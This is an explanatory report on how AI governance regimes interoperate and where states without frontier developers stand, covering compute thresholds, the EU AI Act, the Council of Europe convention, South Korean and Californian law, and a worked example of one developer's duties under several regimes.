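# Interoperability of AI governance regimes and the place of states without frontier developers

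## Which states have no frontier developer, and what does interoperability mean?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence through statutes, technical standards, codes of practice and international agreements. The European Union, a growing number of national governments and bodies such as the G7 have each written such rules for advanced AI, so a company that offers one model worldwide may have to satisfy several sets at once. Interoperability is the degree to which work done to comply with one set counts towards another. The companies that build the most capable models are headquartered in the United States and China, so every other state regulates a technology that foreign companies design, train and release.

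### Models, systems and who bears a duty

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many applications, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The legal term comes from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act). A general-purpose model is not necessarily advanced, since a small language model that runs on a phone may handle many tasks and still perform far below the best models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

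Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the model responds to an input. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act (on ai-act-law.eu), models are essential components of AI systems, but a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission's help desk for the Act gives the example of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it has an interface.

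Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that obligations on a model fall on its developer, while obligations on a system can fall on the firm that builds the product or the organisation that uses it. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi buys a triage assistant from a Kenyan software firm, and the assistant runs on an American model. A rule about systems would apply to the software firm and perhaps the hospital, both of which Kenyan authorities can inspect, but a rule about how the developer must test the model before release would have to be enforced against a company in California.

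Many legal texts do not clearly distinguish AI models from AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) found that definitions of "AI model" are rare and often derive from the definition of a system, which causes practical difficulty when a law gives model providers and system providers separate duties. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, only the EU separates the two concepts in binding law.

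### Training compute

Regulators want to identify the most capable models early, ideally before release, and capability is hard to measure in advance. Several laws therefore rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard approximation for large language models:

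C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words and fragments of words in the training text). The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train.

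The formula applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token, that was initially trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. Using all the parameters would give more than 9 × 10^25, about thirty-one times too many. The legal figure may also be higher than the formula's result, because the Commission counts later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data.

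Developers often keep parameter counts secret. Outsiders can still estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the hours of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. If they lack those hardware details, they can infer compute from test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, checked its score-based estimates against models with known compute and found them wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size is tolerable in a rough ranking but causes problems when a law sets a compute threshold.

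The Commission concedes that even an exact compute figure would be an imperfect guide to capability. A model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 operations. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year. Legislators have set different thresholds. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one above 10^26.

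### Hard law, soft law and interoperability

Hard law consists of rules that courts or authorities can enforce, chiefly statutes and the regulations made under them. Soft law consists of guidance, codes, standards and declarations that they cannot enforce directly. Soft law can still affect how hard law is enforced. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that lawfully ignores them takes some risk.

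Two countries that regulate the same product, such as an electric kettle, can reduce duplication in several ways. Under harmonisation, both countries adopt the same safety rule, so the manufacturer faces one requirement. Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rule but accepts the other's certificate, so a kettle approved in one can be sold in both. Regulatory interoperability is the broader condition in which the regimes remain distinct but compliance or evidence produced for one can be used in the other. Mutual recognition is one way to achieve it. A more limited way is for the second country to accept the laboratory report on insulation and overheating produced for the first, but still require its own test of the plug.

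The literature does not always distinguish interoperability from harmonisation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules" and treats harmonisation as effectively the same, since both simplify the rules that firms face. (It also discusses technical interoperability, the ability of computer systems to connect and exchange data, which is a separate subject.) The narrower usage is worth keeping because the political concessions involved differ so much. Harmonisation requires legislatures to give up rules of their own, and mutual recognition requires regulators to trust foreign ones. Accepting a foreign test report as evidence requires only confidence in how the laboratory ran the test and agreement on what it measured. An AI developer's test of whether its model helps a novice to make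 a biological weapon could then inform regulators in Brussels and Seoul even if EU and Korean law attached different duties to the result.

### Which states host a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model at or above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. They judge this from published third-party estimates as of 30 July 2026. They use this test because such a jurisdiction can regulate at the point where a company sets a model's capabilities.

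Which states count as having a frontier developer depends greatly on the compute threshold. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models from 18 countries above 10^23 operations, a level that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to reach. Epoch AI's later list of models above 10^25, with data to mid-2025, had 33 entries. Most were American, several were Chinese, two came from the French company Mistral AI and one came from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Only American companies had models estimated to be above 10^26.

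| Test | States whose companies passed it |
|---|---|
| A model above 10^23 operations (April 2024) | 18 countries |
| A model above 10^25 operations (mid-2025) | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia |
| A model estimated above 10^26 operations (mid-2025) | United States |
| The most capable model at any time from 2023 to 2025 | United States |

China is thus harder to classify than the phrase "the United States and China" suggests. The highest Chinese figure on Epoch AI's list was 3.6 × 10^25, for Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus. An average error would still leave that model below 10^26, although the largest errors in Epoch AI's check would not. Chinese developers also work with far less hardware than American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

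The argument for counting China is based on its models' capabilities. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model, as roughly comparable to Anthropic's Fable, and attributed the company's efficiency partly to US export controls that had cut Chinese developers off from the most advanced chips. If "frontier" means at or near the limit of current capability, China hosts frontier developers, and a strict compute test understates its position. On this view, the developer states, meaning those where a frontier developer has its headquarters, are the United States and China.

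Schwab and colleagues name France and Canada as boundary cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the 10^26 threshold on estimated compute. Epoch AI put Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of that threshold. Mistral also trails on capability. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, against 139.3 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released that January, and 146.8 for OpenAI's o3, released that April. Still, the stated reason for the test fits France less well than the result does. Although the EU has no frontier developer, Mistral sets its models' capabilities there, where regulators can reach it directly, and its largest models exceed the EU's own threshold for systemic risk.

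The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. Epoch AI lists its models under both countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns models to countries by their researchers' institutions, so one model can add to the totals of several countries. Schwab and colleagues place the UK among the states without a frontier developer, which makes sense if the criterion is where the parent company has its headquarters. There is a good case for that criterion, since the parent controls the money and ultimately the decision to release. But British law applies to the laboratory's London staff and premises, which probably gives the UK more influence over a frontier developer than Japan or Brazil has.

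A third state does not look likely to have a frontier developer soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, leaving less than a fifth for the rest of the world.

### Names for the other states

Writers on AI policy use several labels for countries without frontier developers, and the labels cover different sets of countries. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, divide the world into developer states, where companies build the underlying models, and deployer states, whose businesses adapt those models to particular uses. They acknowledge that developer states also deploy models, and that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a specific purpose) blurs the line. They also count France among the few countries with the most advanced AI companies, although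 it does not qualify under the 10^26 test. The division describes economic roles well but leaves out regulatory influence, so it puts Germany and Malawi in the same category.

In earlier usage, which Schwab and colleagues trace to the analyst Anton Leicht, "AI middle powers" were the most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the wealth criterion and apply the term to any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that affects how companies deploy models. Their twenty jurisdictions include Kenya, Nigeria and Peru as well as Germany, Japan and the EU. The term still excludes small, poor states with none of these advantages, which are the most likely to have no say.

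*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses the third label, "Global Majority", for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as minorities. The label draws attention to exclusion from rule-making, which the other labels leave out, but it applies whether or not a country builds AI. It includes China, which is a developer state, and excludes Canada and Germany, which have no frontier developer. Kenya is a deployer state, an AI middle power and a Global Majority country.

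### Rules without a developer

These categories do not predict which states write rules that others follow or that developers heed. The EU hosts no frontier developer by the 10^26 test, yet it created the legal category of the general-purpose model and attached binding duties to it. South Korea has its own binding AI statute. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, when the group began the Hiroshima Process, the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by how advanced a model is. Most other states without a frontier developer have no comparable influence. National wealth does not fully explain the difference. Switzerland is among the richest countries in the world, but Schwab and colleagues found only one relevant Swiss instrument, which their expert reviewers attributed to reliance on the EU's AI Act.

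## Why were the EU, national and multilateral rules written in parallel?

Governments and international organisations adopted at least eleven significant instruments on AI between 2019 and 2026. The drafters mostly knew of one another's work and often borrowed from it. The instruments still differ because each institution wrote within its own mandate and several projects began before general-purpose models became prominent. The United States and the EU also changed policy after 2024.

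| Instrument | Date | Legal form | Members or territory | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | May 2019 | Soft law | OECD members and other adherents | AI systems |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | Soft law | UNESCO members | AI systems |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Hard law | China | Generative AI services for the public |
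| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | October 2023 | Soft law | G7 | The most advanced AI systems |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Soft law | 28 countries and the EU | Risks from frontier models |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Hard law | EU | AI systems and general-purpose models |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Opened September 2024 | Treaty, not yet in force | 21 signatories | Effects of AI systems on rights and democracy |
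| Japan's AI promotion law | May 2025 | Statute without penalties | Japan | AI research and use |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | September 2025 | Hard law | California | Frontier models |
| South Korea's Framework Act | In force January 2026 | Hard law | South Korea | AI systems, with extra duties above a compute threshold |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Order setting up a voluntary scheme | United States | The most capable models before release |

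### Principles for AI systems, 2019 to 2022

The OECD works on economic cooperation, and its members are mostly rich market economies. Its Recommendation encourages governments to promote AI that is transparent, robust and accountable, partly so that people will trust AI enough to use it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, focused on ethics and advised against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Nearly every state belonged to UNESCO in 2021, but the United States did not.

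The Council of Europe and the EU began work on binding AI rules in the same years. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) dates the treaty's origins to May 2019, when the Council of Europe's ministers called for a study of a possible legal framework. The OECD Recommendation dates from the same month. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

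All this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and all four projects focused on AI systems. Rules about systems tend to sort them by use. This works for software that only ranks job applications, but less well for a model that can also write code and explain chemistry, because its developer cannot list its uses in advance.

### The turn to the most capable models, 2023 and 2024

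G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and adopted its guiding principles and code of conduct on 30 October. The code encourages developers to test their models for risks before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect the trained models from theft. It covers the most advanced AI systems but sets no compute threshold or test score to identify them, so companies largely decide for themselves whether it applies. No authority can punish a company for ignoring the code. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report on their practices through a common questionnaire run by the OECD.

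The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. Onikepe (2024), in *Interoperability in AI Governance*, reports that the EU and ten countries signed the Seoul Declaration, which called for a network of AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that study and test advanced models. China did not sign. From the start, the British institute could advise on policy but not regulate, while the EU's could do both.

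Later summits moved away from safety. The third, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its joint statement. The fourth, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. The network of institutes still exists but is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

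The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators added one during the negotiations. The Act therefore has two layers, an older one that classifies systems by use and a newer one that places duties on model developers.

### How mandates shaped the rules

Stoyanova contrasts the AI Act, which draws on product-safety law, with the Council of Europe's treaty, which follows from the Council's mandate to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a chatbot gave voters false information about an election, a regulator applying the AI Act would examine whether the companies behind the chatbot and its model had met their duties when putting them on the market. Under the treaty, the question would be whether the state had taken measures to protect its democratic processes. China's online content regulator, the Cyberspace Administration,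 led the drafting of the Chinese measures, which make providers responsible for the content their services generate.

Faveri and colleagues describe a dilemma that adds to the divergence. Copying existing rules keeps the overall system simple but entrenches any flaws in them, while writing new rules allows improvements but gives companies one more regime to follow. An institution with a distinct mandate has an obvious reason to write its own rules.

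The drafters of these rules knew of each other's work. In the explanatory report to its treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) lists OECD, UNESCO, G7 and EU texts among those the negotiators took into account. The negotiators adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, as revised in November 2023, and gave harmonising terminology as one reason. The AI Act's definition is also closely aligned with the OECD's, but the Act and the treaty impose different duties.

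### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention, which covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first AI treaty designed to bind the states that join it. The Council's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

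The Council of Europe convention (2024) obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI systems consistent with its human rights obligations and protect its democratic institutions. Other articles cover transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that its workings and use are documented, and that affected people have a way to complain and enough information to contest a decision. States must also have measures to identify and reduce risks, including, where appropriate, testing systems before their first use. Each state must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

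These duties leave states wide discretion. The word "maintain" lets a state rely on existing laws, and according to the explanatory report, the treaty creates no new human rights. Each party must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The treaty has no court of its own, so the parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

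The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor running a welfare system. For other private companies, each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures.

Stoyanova found that the 2022 and early 2023 drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention covered both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct regulation of companies and most of these rights. Civil society groups blamed non-European participants, particularly the United States, for weakening the text. Stoyanova cautions that the influence of individual states is hard to document because the Council of Europe keeps their negotiating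 positions confidential.

A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a public agency or a private firm carries them out. Such activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The exception depends on purpose, so the treaty still covers a system built for both intelligence work and policing when the police use it against ordinary crime. The treaty does not cover national defence because it is outside the Council of Europe's remit. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law.

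None of these provisions creates a duty specific to general-purpose models. The treaty defines AI systems, has no separate category for models and sets no threshold of compute or capability. Its risk measures must take account of a system's "context and intended use", which is hard to specify for a model with thousands of uses. The research exemption also covers much of the period when a model is trained and tested, although the explanatory report adds that the design and development of a system later released should in principle comply with the treaty too. A government could still use the treaty as a reason to regulate general-purpose models, since the report counts model building and fine-tuning as part of a system's lifecycle, but it would have to devise the duties itself.

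The omission was probably deliberate, or at least consistent with the form the negotiators had chosen. In December 2020, the Council of Europe's preparatory committee gave three reasons for a framework convention. Detailed obligations might be premature, states would commit more readily to broad principles, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. By the time the negotiators finished in March 2024, the G7 had singled out the most advanced systems and EU legislators had agreed a chapter on general-purpose models. According to the explanatory report, the treaty nevertheless covers only matters within the Council of Europe's mandate and is not intended to regulate AI technologies "as such".

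The treaty is not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record of the treaty's status, listed 21 signatories and one ratification in October 2026. The ratification is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen member states have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but none has ratified. The other signatories are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The treaty would take effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if the remaining four came in December 2026, it would not be in force before 1 April 2027.

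### Changes of policy after 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. Faveri and colleagues recount that in January 2025 the new Trump administration revoked that order, told departments to rescind what they had done under it, and issued a new one aimed at American dominance in AI. The United States had signed the Council of Europe's treaty only four months earlier. In Canada, an AI bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued.

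Other legislatures went ahead with AI laws of varying strictness. Japan's May 2025 law promotes AI research and use and contains no fines. California's Senate Bill 53 imposes duties concerning "catastrophic risk" from frontier models, a subject on which Congress had passed no law. South Korea's Framework Act combines support for industry with binding duties.

US federal policy then turned partly back towards oversight, this time on national security grounds. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing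 System* (2026) concludes that the result works like a licensing system.

The EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital law. Legislators then separated the AI amendments from the package and fast-tracked them because duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

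Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of sixteen months, and those embedded in products have until 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also add prohibited practices and give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, a larger role. The postponement concerns the Act's older rules, which cover systems. Duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

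*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the Commission's aims as reducing administrative burdens and making the technology sector more competitive. The timing is consistent with the EU responding to American deregulation but does not prove it, since European firms had their own complaints about cost and the technical standards they needed were late. Postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems also affects the Council of Europe's treaty, because the EU declared on ratification that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the Act. The EU made this declaration eight days after its negotiators had agreed to the postponement.

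### Are many overlapping institutions a strength?

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Defenders of such arrangements argue that each institution can do what it is best at and that states can join the ones that suit them. Critics reply that companies and governments can choose the forum with the weakest rules, and that some problems will be no institution's responsibility.

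*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) argues for variety in regulation and concludes that regimes can work together without adopting a single model. It studies 327 policy documents that the African Union, the G20, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) published between 2015 and 2024. All four bodies gave priority to the same ten themes but pursued them by different means, which the paper calls "functional equivalence". Against biased algorithms, for example, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, while the African Union wants datasets that represent African cultures.

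The evidence from Turobov and colleagues shows agreement on topics better than it shows equivalence of results. The ten themes include gender equality, climate policy and the digital economy, which are too broad to guide a developer's testing. Policy documents also cannot show whether a sandbox and a more representative dataset reduce bias by similar amounts. Some of the differences are conflicts. The African Union asserts sovereignty over data, while APEC promotes its free movement across borders. Both positions may be reasonable responses to local conditions, as Turobov and colleagues argue, but a company moving customer records from Kenya to Singapore faces opposite expectations.

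Events since 2019 give the defenders some better evidence. The OECD supplied a definition that the EU and the Council of Europe both used, and it now runs the reporting for the G7's code, so there is a division of labour. Flexible membership allowed China to take part at Bletchley, although it belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. Overlap also provided a backup when the federal government revoked Biden's order, because California was free to legislate and neither the AI Act nor the Hiroshima code depended on Washington's consent. A single world body led by the United States might have stalled in January 2025.

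Forum-shopping is harder for companies than for governments. Faveri and colleagues warn that companies operating across borders may engage in "regulatory venue shopping". The AI Act limits this because it applies to any provider that places AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a company that wants to avoid the Act has to give up European customers. For governments, membership terms flexible enough to attract reluctant states also make it easy to leave. The United States took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty and signed it but has not ratified it, and it could decline to sign the Paris statement without legal consequences.

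Gaps are the more serious problem. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's treaty has its own exclusions for defence and national security. Each exclusion makes sense given the mandate of the institution that wrote it, but the result is that Europe's two main legal instruments on AI barely cover some of the most dangerous uses. The instruments aimed at the most capable models have a different weakness. The Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration are voluntary, while the binding instruments, in the EU, California and South Korea, each cover a single jurisdiction.

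Some analysts doubt that better design would help. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument from Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, that private control of data on model capabilities, rivalry between states and weak enforcement powers block meaningful global coordination. On this account, coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where institutions already exist to build on. The record since 2019 is consistent with that if "meaningful" means binding. Without a crisis, governments including the United States and China agreed at Bletchley on a description of the risks but accepted no enforceable duty to reduce them. If the Chatham House account is right, one reason to keep the present institutions, even where they overlap, is that later agreements could build on them.

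## What happens when one model falls under several regimes?

Suppose an American company trains two large language models and sells access to both in the EU, South Korea and California. It trains Model A, which has 400 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, and Model B, which has 1 trillion parameters, on 30 trillion. Both are dense models, so the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token applies directly:

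Model A: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Model B: 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 operations

The EU's AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) all use training compute to identify models subject to extra duties. Model A exceeds only the EU's threshold. Model B exceeds all three, although in South Korea compute alone does not determine whether the extra duties apply.

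### How each threshold applies

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, still gives that figure. Model A's training took 3.6 times that many operations, and Model B's took eighteen times as many. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. A company that has budgeted for a run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations may know before training begins that its model will meet the condition.

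The company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Model A has the better case because it took a fifth of Model B's compute, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* links systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Still, the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission does not intend rebuttal to be routine. A low compute figure does not guarantee an exemption either, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other criteria.

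The EU's figure dates from 2023 and may not last. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation when technical progress makes that necessary. If the Commission set it at 10^26, Model A would escape the presumption and the EU's figure would match the other two.

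South Korea's Enforcement Decree, which took effect with the Framework Act in January 2026, sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them. Its training must have used at least 10^26 operations, it must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must be capable of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. Model A does not meet the compute condition, so the other two need not be assessed. Model B meets it, but the other two conditions have no numerical test, and a model that is state of the art at its release may be ordinary two years later. Compute is therefore necessary but not sufficient in South Korea, whereas the EU treats it as sufficient unless the developer proves otherwise.

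*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) records SB 53 as taking effect on 1 January 2026. The law counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. Model B qualifies as a frontier model, but Model A does not. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company in this example earned $2 billion, so it qualifies.

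Model B exceeds the 10^26 threshold by so little that an outside estimate with Epoch AI's average error could put it on either side, so regulators would depend on the company's own records. If Model B used only 100 billion of its parameters for each token, its training would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations and it would exceed only the EU's threshold, even if it performed nearly as well.

| Regime | Duty | Model A | Model B |
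|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Technical documentation, information for firms building on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Model evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Yes, unless rebutted | Yes, unless rebutted |
| South Korea | Telling users that a service uses generative AI | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Risk management throughout the system's life, incident monitoring, submission of results to the government | No | Only if it also passes the state-of-the-art and severity tests |
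| California | Transparency report at release, reports of critical safety incidents | No | Yes |
| California | Published risk framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes, because revenue exceeds $500 million |

### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, for regulators to inspect on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Because the company is outside the EU, Article 54 also requires it to appoint a representative there.

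Developers that release a model's parameters and other key information under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the two kinds of documentation. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so publishing Model A's parameters would not exempt the company unless it first rebutted the presumption of systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this risk stems from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products built on the model. Under the text in SpringLex's *Article 55*, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks,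 report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it from attack. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations.

A developer does not necessarily avoid these duties by keeping a model in-house. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover models a company never releases publicly. This matters because a developer can use its most capable model internally, for example to write code, well before releasing it to customers.

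### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify which risks a developer must test for, how to decide whether a risk is acceptable, or who in the company should be responsible. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters expand on the Article 53 duties, and its safety and security chapter expands on those in Article 55. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

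A signatory to the safety and security chapter writes a framework explaining how it will identify, evaluate and limit systemic risks. The chapter names four kinds of risk to examine: loss of control, large-scale manipulation, offensive cyber capability, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing Model B, the company would state the level of each risk it would accept, test the model against those levels and send the AI Office a report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the Code also requires monitoring after release.

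The Code even covers how a company divides responsibility for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one of the Code's commitments, identifies four responsibilities that a signatory must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For Model B, a board committee might oversee risk, the executive in charge of the model might own it, a risk team might monitor it, and internal auditors might check the arrangement. The signatory must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The analysis includes a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities because it finds that this part of the Code most needs clarification.

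Under Article 53, the company gains a legal presumption of conformity only by complying with a harmonised standard, and only for the duties that the standard covers. Europe's recognised standards bodies draft these standards at the Commission's request. If one existed for model evaluation and the company followed it, the Commission would have to start by presuming that the evaluation was adequate. Signing the Code does not create this presumption. A signatory can use its adherence to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may still find the evidence insufficient. A developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

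The practical difference is smaller than the legal one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines indicate that, for signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. A signatory therefore knows roughly what the Commission will examine, whereas Meta has to persuade the Commission that a different method is good enough. The Code can serve this purpose only until a harmonised standard replaces it.

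### What South Korea and California require

The Framework Act's main safety duties apply to AI systems, not models. If Model B passes all three tests, Article 32 requires the company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The company must also maintain arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties broadly resemble the EU's but lack the Code's detail on dangerous capabilities. Any company offering a generative AI service in South Korea must also tell users in advance that the service uses generative AI and label the output. That duty has no compute threshold, so it applies to services built on either model.

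SB 53 relies more on publication. A frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains in a comparison with American law, a large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework describes how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes when a model passes a capability threshold. The company chooses those thresholds itself. California can penalise it for breaking its own framework, but the statute sets no minimum level of safety that Model B must reach.

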